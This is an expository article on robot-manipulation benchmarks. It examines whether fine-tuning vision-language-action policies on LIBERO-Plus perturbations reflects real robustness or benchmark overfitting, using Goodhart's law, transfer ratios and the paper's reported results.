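# Training robot policies on a robustness benchmark's own perturbations: generalization or overfitting?

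## Robot policies, perturbation benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Robustness benchmarks for robot manipulation test whether a robot can still complete simulated tasks, like putting a bowl on a plate, when researchers change conditions such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. Since 2025, researchers have also trained robot controllers on the same kinds of changes that these benchmarks test, and scores have risen, sometimes by tens of percentage points. It is still an open question how much of that rise comes from broader robustness and how much from fitting a known list of changes.

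### Learning from demonstrations

A policy maps observations to actions. In manipulation, the observations are camera images, a written instruction and often the state of the arm's joints. Each action is a small movement of the robot's hand, and the policy outputs many of these per minute or per second.

Most such policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task by remote control, and the recording of what the sensors registered and what the person did at each step is a demonstration. Training then turns control into prediction: given the observations up to a step, output the action that the person took. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, minimises the average prediction error over all demonstrations. For tasks T¹ to Tᴷ with demonstration sets D¹ to Dᴷ, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the objective in essentially this form:

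$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{D^k}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T^k),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, o the observations, a the demonstrated action and L the penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula does not include task success. When the policy runs, each action changes the scene and therefore the next image, so small errors can lead the arm into situations that no demonstration contains. Researchers measure success separately by letting the policy attempt the task, and each attempt is called a rollout.

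A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It is usually built on a large pretrained image-and-text model. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely used open VLA with seven billion parameters. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a small network converts these into input for the language model Llama 2, and the language model produces the action. An action consists of seven numbers, three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token in the model's vocabulary, so the model predicts actions the same way it predicts words. They trained it on about 970,000 recorded robot episodes.

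A model of this kind rarely works well on a new robot or task set without further training, so developers fine-tune it by continuing to train the existing weights on a small set of demonstrations from the new setting. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared ways of doing this and settled on having the model output several future actions at once, as continuous numbers. The resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 97.1% success on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA. The version that scored 97.1% also receives an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, which matters when someone moves the other camera. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of the four groups of tasks, while the variant OpenVLA-OFT_m was trained on all four together.

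### LIBERO and its success rate

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm. VLA researchers mostly use it as a general test of manipulation skill, with four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls that differ only in location. LIBERO-Object varies the object that the robot must move. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement the same and varies what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks.

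Each task has an instruction, a distribution of starting states and a goal that the simulator can check. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the goal is that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. A rollout succeeds only if both conditions hold before time runs out, and the success rate is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. Liu and colleagues supply 50 human demonstrations per task and ran 20 rollouts per task. The later convention, which *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) still follows, is 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 over the four suites.

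The success rate is a coarse measure because it records only whether the robot completes the task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that altered conditions can change how an arm moves even in successful rollouts. The success rate is also not quite independent of training. Kim and colleagues tested their models every 50,000 training steps and reported the best result of each run, so they used the same test to select each model and to evaluate it.

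Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 arXiv papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The LIBERO score serves as a proxy for general skill, which is useful only as long as a high score is evidence of that skill. There are reasons to doubt that it is. Most recent VLAs score above 95%, but LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes by little more than small shifts in where objects start, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-X*. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the experimenters replaced the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm reached for the soup as if nothing had changed. This example doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it is what one would expect from a policy that replays a familiar motion whenever the scene looks familiar.

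### What a perturbation benchmark adds

A perturbation benchmark keeps the tasks and changes the conditions. Fei, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known one for LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus, in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026.

For the task "push the plate to the front of the stove", the benchmark's camera perturbations move the camera that overlooks the scene. They can pull it back to as much as twice the original distance, shift it around a sphere centred on the scene, or rotate it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The stove and plate stay where they are but occupy different pixels in the image. A lighting perturbation changes the colour or direction of the light, the strength of reflections, or whether objects cast shadows, so the plate may look red. For a language perturbation, a language model rewrites the instruction. One version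 adds an irrelevant clause about turning on the burner, and another calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". In all of these cases, the arm motion that solved the original task is still correct.

A perturbation family is one kind of change, such as a change in camera viewpoint. A perturbation instance is one specific setting within a family, such as a camera moved by 30 degrees. LIBERO-Plus has seven families and 10,030 instances.

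| Family | What changes | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position and orientation of the overview camera | 1,599 |
| Robot initial state | Starting joint angles of the arm | 1,550 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, reflections, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and of the work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Three kinds of blur, fog, distortion as through textured glass | 1,601 |
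| Object layout | Extra objects in the scene, or a shifted target object | 1,525 |

The benchmark's designers decide where one perturbation family ends and the next begins. Fei and colleagues divide the seven families into 21 components. Fog and motion blur could both count as sensor noise, or each could just as well be its own family. This choice affects any claim that a policy can handle a family it wasn't trained on.

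The families also differ in whether they change the required motion. Moving the camera, changing the light or rewording the instruction alters only the policy's input, while shifting the target object or starting the arm in another pose calls for a different motion. Fei and colleagues could therefore easily produce training data for the families that alter only the input, by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. They left changes of object pose out of the training set because automatically generated motions were too unreliable.

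Scores fall by very different amounts under these changes. In the analysis Fei and colleagues ran before assembling the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks, 59.7% with the camera moved, 85.8% with new lighting and 81.5% with reworded instructions. A version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8% when the overview camera moved, so much of the full model's tolerance came from the wrist camera's image, which the perturbation did not change. The mild drop with reworded instructions may likewise reflect a policy that largely ignores the instruction, since OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when the experimenters deleted the instruction altogether.

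To build LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate instances and discarded those that all or most of a set of existing models solved. The remaining instances are harder than a random draw of perturbations would be. A score of 70% is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how often a policy would succeed if someone bumped the camera.

### Why Goodhart's law comes up

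Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about statistical regularities that break down when used for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the short form to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms for this breakdown.

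Goodhart's law is relevant here because LIBERO-Plus provides both a test and a way to train for it. Fei and colleagues used the automated pipeline that made the test instances to make a training set of over 20,000 successful trajectories, then fine-tuned a model on it. Anyone can do the same using the *LIBERO-plus* page in the documentation for LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library. The page offers both the perturbed tests and a matching training dataset, and its example training command runs the perturbed tests at intervals during training. Some papers now report two scores. *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives a zero-shot score for a model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO data and a second score after fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus training set.

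A policy tested zero-shot has not been trained specifically for moved cameras or fog, so its success with them is some evidence that it would also cope with changes the benchmark's designers did not think of. Once the training data include moved cameras and fog, success with them is weaker evidence of robustness to other changes. The leaderboard score has the same name in both cases and is computed on the same 10,030 instances.

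Training on a benchmark's perturbations may also be a legitimate repair, because these policies may be failing for lack of variety in their training data. Wang and colleagues observe that LIBERO's demonstrations for a given task follow nearly the same path every time, and they attribute much of the overfitting to this. A developer who adds moved cameras to the data may therefore be fixing the defect that the benchmark exposed. Wang and colleagues add that LIBERO-Plus's training set fixes it only in part, since replayed trajectories are no more diverse than the originals. Generalization and overfitting would both raise the score on perturbations that the policy trained on. They predict different results on conditions that the training data left out, so a gain is stronger evidence of generalization when the test conditions are further from the training set.

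### The ladder of separation

That distance can be small or large. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy on images from moved cameras and then tests it in one of the following ways.

1. **Same instances.** The test uses the very camera positions that the training data contain. A gain shows that the model can fit the data, and memorising the individual cases would be enough to produce it.
2. **Same family, new settings.** The training cameras stand at 25 and 35 degrees and the test camera at 30. This excludes copying, but a policy can still succeed by interpolating between positions it knows. LIBERO-Plus's own training set belongs here for most families: Fei and colleagues kept its camera angles 5 degrees away from those of the test, a narrow gap in a benchmark whose camera shifts reach 75 degrees.
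3. **Same families on new tasks.** The policy trains with moved cameras on some tasks and with the ordinary camera on the others, and the test moves the camera on those others. A gain now means that tolerance of a moved camera carries over to objects and motions that it never accompanied in training.
4. **Held-out family.** The test applies a kind of change that appears nowhere in the training data, for instance a new starting pose of the arm after training on cameras and lighting. Gains here bear directly on the question of wider robustness.
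5. **Another benchmark.** The same trained model, without further fine-tuning, faces tasks and perturbations that other people designed in other scenes.

The order is rough because new tasks and held-out families separate training from test in different ways, and an experimenter can require both at once. How far a held-out family is from training also depends on the most similar family in the training set. After training on Gaussian blur, fog is a much smaller step than a new arm pose, though both would count as held out if each noise type were its own family.

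A test on another benchmark is the most demanding and also the hardest to interpret, because a low score may be due to the perturbation, unfamiliar objects or a different arm. High scores on several benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods on each, so new papers almost always claim the best result on every one. A policy trained separately for each of three benchmarks has passed three less demanding tests, since it was trained for every benchmark it was tested on.

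## What a score recovery can and cannot show in principle

A LIBERO-Plus total is an average over instances, so each perturbation family counts in proportion to its number of instances. Let L be the set of families that the benchmark lists, s_f(π) the success rate of policy π on family f, and w_f that family's share of the instances. The benchmark score is then a metric M:

$$M(\pi)=\sum_{f\in L} w_f\,s_f(\pi),\qquad \sum_{f\in L} w_f=1$$

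In LIBERO-Plus, the weights of the seven perturbation families in the total score range from 10.7% for background textures to 16.0% for sensor noise. The weighted average of OpenVLA-OFT_m's family scores is 67.9%, which matches the total that Fei and colleagues report. A gain of ten points on moved cameras would raise that total by 1.6 points.

These weights depend partly on how hard each family was for the models of 2025, because every family started with 2,000 candidate instances and lost the ones that existing models solved easily. The weights do not reflect how often each change happens in a kitchen.

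### From the score to the goal

The goal behind the benchmark is success under whatever conditions a robot meets. Those include changes that nobody put on the list, such as a partly covered lens, a higher table or a delay between camera and arm. Let U be the set of unlisted families and v the weight that each family, listed or not, has in actual use. The goal G is the same kind of sum over a wider set:

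$$G(\pi)=\sum_{f\in L} v_f\,s_f(\pi)+\sum_{u\in U} v_u\,s_u(\pi)$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the benchmark score by ΔM, the score recovery. Let V be the total weight of the unlisted families, and assume for simplicity that the listed families matter in use in the same proportions as in the benchmark. The change in the goal is

$$\Delta G=(1-V)\,\Delta M+V\,\bar{\Delta}_U$$

where the last factor is the average gain on the unlisted families. The benchmark does not measure it. Take a recovery of 10 points, unlisted families with 30% of the weight, and a policy that succeeded half the time on them before fine-tuning. Its success there could fall to zero or rise to 100%, so the change in G could lie anywhere between −8 and +22 points. The recovery alone does not even fix the sign. Only an assumption about how gains on trained families carry over to other families can narrow that range.

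### The transfer ratio and the matched control

The transfer ratio ρ puts a number on this assumption. It is the average gain on held-out families divided by the average gain on trained families:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{average gain on held-out families}}{\text{average gain on trained families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the policy improved as much on changes it never trained on as on those it did. A ratio of 0 means that the improvement stopped at the trained families, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse elsewhere. If all families have equal weight and the unlisted ones behave like the held-out ones, the change in the goal becomes

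$$\Delta G=\Delta M\,(1-V+\rho V)$$

With V at 30%, a 10-point recovery is worth 7 points when ρ is 0 and 10 points when ρ is 1. It does net harm only if ρ falls below about −2.3. With V at 90% and ρ at 0, the same recovery is worth 1 point. The value of a recovery therefore depends on two unknown numbers, V and ρ, and sceptics who discuss only transfer leave out V.

Measuring ρ on held-out families doesn't fully remove the assumption, because experimenters can hold out only families they have thought of, and the worry is about families nobody thought of. The ratio also needs careful estimation, since a family that starts at 95% can gain only five percentage points and a small denominator makes the ratio unstable.

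Fine-tuning on perturbed demonstrations both exposes the policy to perturbations and gives it more training. A matched control separates these effects by giving a copy of the starting policy the same amount of extra training on data without the perturbations. Any difference between the two fine-tuned policies is the effect of the perturbations. The raw recovery, meaning the gain over the starting policy, overstates this effect if extra training of any kind helps. It understates the effect if more training on ordinary demonstrations makes the policy more dependent on one familiar scene, because the control then scores below the starting policy.

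In a hypothetical example, a benchmark gives equal weight to three perturbation families. Two developers fine-tune the same starting policy on all three, producing policies A and B. Neither the benchmark nor the developers' training includes a fourth family, a partly covered lens.

| Success rate, % | Starting policy | Matched control | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 40 | 44 | 80 | 80 |
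| New lighting | 70 | 73 | 80 | 80 |
| Sensor noise | 70 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| **Benchmark score** | **60** | **63** | **80** | **80** |
| Lens partly covered | 50 | 53 | 53 | 67 |

Both policies recover 20 points, or 17 after subtracting the control's gain. Policy A has learned what the table looks like from the training viewpoints and under the training lights, while Policy B has learned to locate the bowl from whatever part of the image is usable. On the covered lens, A gains three points, the same as the control, so its transfer ratio is 0. Without the control, those three points would have looked like weak transfer. B gains 14 points more than the control, a ratio of 14/17, or about 0.8. The two policies have the same benchmark score, but their performance in use differs by 14 points times the weight of covered lenses, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

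### Four ways for the score and the goal to come apart

Goodhart's law is about this kind of gap between M and G. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four variants by cause, all of which could plausibly occur in robot benchmarks.

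In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so picking the policy with the highest score tends to favor one whose error raised its score. Developers do this when they use benchmark scores to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If a policy truly succeeds 80% of the time, its score over 2,000 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a developer tests ten such checkpoints with independent errors, the best score will on average be about 1.4 points above the true rate. With one rollout on each of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 instances, the excess shrinks to about 0.6 points. Jiang and colleagues picked the best of several checkpoints for their own small test policy, and disclose this in a footnote.

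Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid the regressional effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the variant that seems easiest to beat. Developers can easily correct for it when selecting checkpoints by running the chosen checkpoint again on fresh rollouts and reporting that result. In any case, selection noise of about one point cannot explain recoveries of tens of points.

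Normally distributed errors are the mild case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Long-tailed discrepancies make the strong form more likely. A leaderboard might have such a tail if most scores tracked wider robustness to within a few points, while a handful from policies fitted to the tested perturbation families overshot it by 20 or 30. Choosing the top entry would then mostly select for overshoot instead of wider robustness.

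Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so that measured speed and wind damage are related differently above that limit. Similarly, a robot benchmark could have a leaderboard whose entries below 75% all trained on ordinary data and whose entries above 75% all trained on the benchmark's perturbations. A researcher might check the lower group and find that higher scores go with better results on a real robot. The researcher could not infer from this that the same relationship holds for a policy at 90%, because that policy trained on the perturbations.

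Both of these variants can arise just from selecting among existing policies. Training on the benchmark's perturbations is an intervention, so it falls under the causal variant. The camera instances of LIBERO-Plus all show LIBERO's objects and tables rendered by one simulator. A policy can therefore raise its camera score by learning how these scenes look from many angles in this renderer, without learning to cope with moved cameras in general. That comes close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric and changes nothing else, as when a teacher changes the grades.

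In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, a teacher trains general test-taking skill. Students improve on two correlated tests, but the correlation between the tests falls because the remaining differences between students now come from other factors. They add that the overall outcome need not be worse. Similarly, fine-tuning on perturbed scenes could make every policy more robust while making the benchmark worse at ranking them, so a loss of information in the score would not show that the policies had gained nothing.

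The adversarial variant requires more than one party. Readers use the score to find robust policies, while researchers also want their paper to report the best result. Even without cheating, a team that knows readers compare totals has a reason to focus on heavily weighted perturbation families whose training data is easy to generate, and to neglect problems outside the benchmark. Camera and noise instances together make up 32% of LIBERO-Plus, and training data for both is easy to generate by replaying demonstrations.

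Müller (2019), in *Measuring progress in robotics*, described the same pattern before VLAs existed. He called it the "measure-target confusion", in which the field mistakes a measure of progress for progress itself. He reports a 2012 conversation with a senior speech-recognition researcher, who found shared benchmarks extremely useful but also thought they had stifled progress. Teams designed systems to the test and ignored whatever it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions in video. This is anecdotal, as Müller admits, but the neglected cues are a good analogy for a perturbation family that a benchmark doesn't list.

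Müller's general claim that "performance on a benchmark is performance on the benchmark only" is too strong. He writes later in the paper that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target, which assumes some transfer. His remedy is to combine better benchmarks with testing in real settings and qualitative judgement. Fei and colleagues cite him when they criticise evaluation under fixed, ideal conditions, but his argument applies equally to a longer list of conditions once developers start training for those conditions.

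### The case for training on the perturbations

Roboticists have long trained models on deliberately varied data to help them generalize, a method called domain randomization. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that with enough variability in simulation, a model will work in the real world without further training. They trained a network to find objects on a table using only crude simulated images. They randomized the camera positions, lights, image noise and distractor objects, and used random colours, gradients and checker patterns as textures. On 480 real webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the trained detectors picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter. Real tables don't look like random checker patterns, so the network had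 not simply memorized the test conditions.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal reason to expect this. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as the position of an object, and on irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over random draws of both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DR}=\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y|x,e}\big[\,l(o(x,e),y)\,\big]$$

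If the correct output y (for a robot policy, the demonstrated action) does not depend on the perturbed factor e, the network does best by giving the same output for every value of e. This argument fits lighting well. A moved camera is harder for the policy, which has to work out where things are relative to the arm. The argument doesn't apply to a new starting pose of the arm, because the correct action depends on the pose.

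In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) extended the method with an algorithm that automatically widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy performed well under the current range. They reasoned that a network with limited capacity cannot memorise a separate solution for each of enough conditions, so it has to learn to adapt. Their best policy, trained entirely in simulation, completed a full scramble of a Rubik's cube on a real robot hand, which is equivalent to solving it, in 2 of 10 trials. It also kept turning the cube when they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe, none of which it had trained on. They did not count successes under these disturbances, so the result shows that such transfer can happen but not how often.

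Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) also prove a mathematical guarantee in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They model the simulator as a set of possible environments and assume that the real one is among them, although nobody knows which. Over H time steps, the policy that does best on average over the set falls short of the best policy for the real environment by an amount that grows no faster than roughly the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The proof requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded time, and that the policy can use its history to identify which environment it is in. Nora, one of the VLAs that Fei and colleagues tested, processes a single camera frame at a time, so it could not use its history this way.

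The argument for fitting the perturbations is strongest when deployment varies only in the listed ways. If a company runs an arm at a fixed station where people bump the camera and the light changes through the day, V is close to zero and the recovery is nearly the whole benefit, whatever the transfer ratio. Müller's own example of a welding robot supports this. The robot's speed in one factory carries over to the next because the manufacturer can specify the conditions. The LIBERO-Plus list isn't arbitrary either, since Fei and colleagues drew it from a review of earlier robustness benchmarks and chose it to cover all the inputs of a VLA.

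### Which premise each side needs

Results from domain randomization are good evidence for training on perturbations, but weaker evidence that a recovered score reflects general robustness. Tobin and colleagues tested on real photographs and Akkaya and colleagues on a real robot hand, both outside the simulator that produced the training data. A recovery on LIBERO-Plus is measured in the same simulator as the training data, and mostly on the same families of perturbations.

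Akkaya and colleagues also ran a comparison that closely resembles policies A and B. The task was to turn a block in the hand to one requested orientation after another, and the score was the number of consecutive successes, up to 50. One policy trained on fixed, hand-designed ranges of variation, which the simulated test also used. Another trained for the same time, with the same settings, on the much broader ranges that the algorithm had found. In simulation the narrow policy scored slightly higher, 42.5 against 40.5, but on the real hand it scored only 2.7 against the broad policy's 13.3. With ten trials per policy on the robot, that last gap is a little under three standard errors, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

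Training on broad variation may still leave a model weak on a family of perturbations missing from the training data. When Tobin and colleagues removed distractor objects from the training images but kept the random textures, lights and cameras, the average error on real scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. On scenes with only the target object, it rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Their full method, which included distractors in training, also worked on new kinds of distractors. A detector trained with geometric shapes as distractors picked out a can of Spam among other food items in 9 of 10 attempts.

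Someone who defends a score recovery as real progress can therefore rely on either of two premises. The first, coverage, is that the conditions of use fall within the families and ranges that the policy trained on. Chen and colleagues' theorem rests on a premise of this kind. The second is that the training variation was wide enough to force the policy to learn a general solution, which would give a high transfer ratio even for unlisted changes. The claim that the recovery is overfitting requires both a substantial weight on unlisted conditions and a low transfer ratio. The more modest objection, that a recovered score is not yet evidence of wider robustness, requires only that nobody has measured the ratio.

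Covering each perturbation family separately also misses real conditions in which several things change at once. LIBERO-Plus assigns each instance to one family, but Fei and colleagues separately tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of perturbations and found that it consistently did worse than it would if their effects were independent. For example, if a moved camera leaves 60% of the original successes and noise leaves 80%, independent effects would leave 48% when both occur. The policy they tested had no perturbation training, so it remains open whether fine-tuning on one change at a time would close the gap.

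## Training and testing on the same perturbation families: the LIBERO-Plus experiment

An experiment in the LIBERO-Plus paper comes close to measuring a transfer ratio, although Fei and colleagues did not design it for that. They fine-tuned one policy on perturbed demonstrations and tested it on the full benchmark. It scored 79.5% overall, compared with 67.9% for OpenVLA-OFT_m, which was trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The training data covered six of the seven perturbation families. The seventh, the arm's starting pose, is therefore a held-out family, though the paper does not discuss it as one.

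### Replaying recorded motions in changed scenes

LIBERO's recordings store the state of the simulated scene and the action at each step. To make a new training example, Fei and colleagues loaded a task, changed one thing about it, and had the simulated arm repeat the recorded actions. They kept the result only if the task succeeded. Each example they kept pairs new images or a new instruction with the old actions. They also deleted steps in which the recorded action did nothing. The method takes little human effort because nobody has to steer the arm again.

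LIBERO-Plus collected 22,400 trajectories this way and kept over 20,000. The four LIBERO suites have 2,000 human demonstrations in total, so the training set contains about ten versions of each motion on average. The versions look different, but the arm follows the same path in all of them.

Added objects are harder to handle by replay than new lights or textures because the arm can hit them. When it does, the replay fails and is left out of the data. The remaining replays include only objects that the original motion happened to miss, so the policy gets no examples of an arm going around an obstacle. One of the failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate is an arm that collides with an added object because it does not rotate out of the way.

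Replay fails when the correct motion changes. The recorded actions are small relative movements, so an arm that starts slightly too far left will close its gripper slightly to the left of the bowl. The training data leaves out moved target objects because replay was unreliable for them. Fei and colleagues give no reason for leaving out changes to the starting pose, but the same limitation would explain it.

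| Family | Trajectories collected | How the training data differ from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 4,000 | Camera angles 5° away from the test angles |
| Sensor noise | 4,000 | Other parameter settings |
| Lighting | 4,000 | Other parameter settings |
| Background | 4,000 | Other textures for walls, tables and floors |
| Language | 4,000 | Newly generated rewordings |
| Object layout | 2,400 | Other added objects and positions; no moved targets |
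| Robot initial state | None | Not in the training data |

These rules prevent exact copies, but most do little more. For a camera one metre from the scene, 5 degrees is a shift of about nine centimetres. The noise rule requires only that the settings differ. The test blurs images with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation runs from 1 to 10, so a training image blurred with a value between two test values would satisfy the rule. The texture rule is stronger because wall textures don't vary along a single scale, so a new one can't simply fall between two test textures. All the training data also come from the same 40 tasks as the test.

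### The fine-tuning run

Fei and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on eight GPUs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They report a batch size of 2 per GPU (16 examples per step) in the preprint but 64 per GPU (512 per step) in the supplement to the CVPR version, with every other setting unchanged. Over the whole run, the policy would have processed 1.6 million examples in the first case and 51.2 million in the second. One of the two batch sizes is presumably a mistake, and anyone building a matched control needs to know which is correct to match the amount of training.

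They call the resulting policy OpenVLA-OFT+ and tested it with one rollout on each of the benchmark's 10,030 instances. According to *parc2026-openvla-oft-plus-base*, argo11's copy of the developers' model card on Hugging Face, the only change users need to make to LIBERO's evaluation settings is to reduce the number of attempts per task from 50 to 1.

### Where the 11.6 points come from

The table below gives the success rates that Fei and colleagues report for each family, averaged over the four suites. The last column gives the number of points each family adds to the total, calculated as its gain over OpenVLA-OFT_m times its share of the instances.

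| Family | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT_m | OpenVLA-OFT+ | Change from OFT | Change from OFT_m | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 55.6 | 92.8 | +36.4 | +37.2 | 5.9 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 78.6 | 89.3 | +13.5 | +10.7 | 1.7 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 68.7 | 77.6 | +3.4 | +8.9 | 1.4 |
| Robot initial state | 31.9 | 21.7 | 30.3 | −1.6 | +8.6 | 1.3 |
| Language | 79.5 | 81.0 | 85.8 | +6.3 | +4.8 | 0.7 |
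| Background | 93.3 | 91.0 | 93.9 | +0.6 | +2.9 | 0.3 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 92.7 | 94.9 | +6.2 | +2.2 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **69.6** | **67.9** | **79.5** | **+9.9** | **+11.6** | **11.6** |

The preprint's main table has slightly different totals of 70.0, 68.1 and 79.6. Most of the difference comes from the background column, which lists scores on the LIBERO-Spatial suite alone for all ten baseline policies but the four-suite average for OpenVLA-OFT+. This error makes the fine-tuned policy's gain on backgrounds appear to be 1.6 points when it should be 2.9.

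Instances with moved cameras account for about half of the gain. OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeded on roughly 1,165 more instances than OpenVLA-OFT_m, and about 595 of those were camera instances. Outside the camera family, the score rose from 70.3% to 77.0% (6.8 points before rounding), a real improvement but a smaller one than the overall gain.

On camera perturbations, OpenVLA-OFT+ beat OpenVLA-OFT_m by at least 26 points in all four suites. It succeeded on over 93% of the camera instances in every suite except LIBERO-Long, where it reached 82.6%. Sampling error on 1,599 rollouts is between one and two points. The policy did learn to tolerate the camera placements that LIBERO-Plus uses.

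Fei and colleagues overstate OpenVLA-OFT+'s lead on camera perturbations. They write that it surpasses the next best model by 37.2 points, but this is its gain over OpenVLA-OFT_m, which ranked third among the baselines in this family. The next best model was π0-Fast, a VLA that compresses sequences of actions into tokens before predicting them. It scored 65.1% without any training on the perturbed data, so the lead is 27.7 points.

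It is less clear how the policy copes with a moved camera. It may have learned to work out where things are from any angle, or to rely less on the overview camera and more on the wrist camera, whose view the perturbation doesn't change. At least some policies can rely on the wrist camera in this way. When Fei and colleagues replaced the overview image with a black frame for several policies that have a wrist camera, the policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. A policy that had learned to rely on its wrist camera would also cope with some unlisted problems, such as a covered overview lens, but it would do badly if someone knocked the wrist camera out of position. Repeating the black-frame test on OpenVLA-OFT+ would help to distinguish the two explanations.

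The language gain is weaker than its average suggests. Training on 4,000 trajectories with new wordings seems to have done little in LIBERO-Goal, where wording matters most because every task has the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeded on 55.1% of the reworded instructions in that suite, against 53.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 47.6% for OpenVLA-OFT_m, with a standard error of about 3.5 points on each difference. It scored between 94.8% and 100% in the other three suites.

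### The family missing from the training data

OpenVLA-OFT+ had training data for every one of the seven perturbation families except the arm's starting pose, where it succeeded on 30.3% of instances. Two policies trained only on ordinary demonstrations could serve as the baseline, and OpenVLA-OFT+ did better than one and worse than the other on this family.

Compared with OpenVLA-OFT_m, the score rose by 8.6 points on the held-out family and by an average of 11.1 points on the six trained families, giving a transfer ratio (8.6/11.1) of about 0.8. By this measure, most of the improvement carried over to a kind of perturbation that was not in the training data.

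Compared with OpenVLA-OFT, the held-out family fell by 1.6 points, while the trained families again rose by 11.1 points on average. The ratio of the held-out change to the trained change is about −0.1, so none of the improvement carried over to the held-out family.

Random variation in the rollouts can't explain why these two ratios differ so much. With 1,550 rollouts per policy, the standard error of each difference is about 1.6 or 1.7 points, if the rollouts are independent. That puts the 95% interval for the first ratio at roughly 0.5 to 1.1 and for the second at roughly −0.4 to 0.15. The intervals reflect only chance in the test. Fei and colleagues report a single fine-tuned policy, and a policy trained with a different random seed might have scored several points higher or lower on a family it wasn't trained on.

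The answer depends on which policy the fine-tuning started from, and the paper is ambiguous about this. Fei and colleagues say in the preprint that they ran "mixed fine-tuning" from "the official OpenVLA-OFT weights", and the supplement to the CVPR version has the same wording. argo11's copy of the model card describes OpenVLA-OFT+ as OpenVLA-OFT with a further round of mixed training on the LIBERO-Plus data, and OpenVLA-OFT_m as OpenVLA-OFT with mixed training. These descriptions would fit either starting point.

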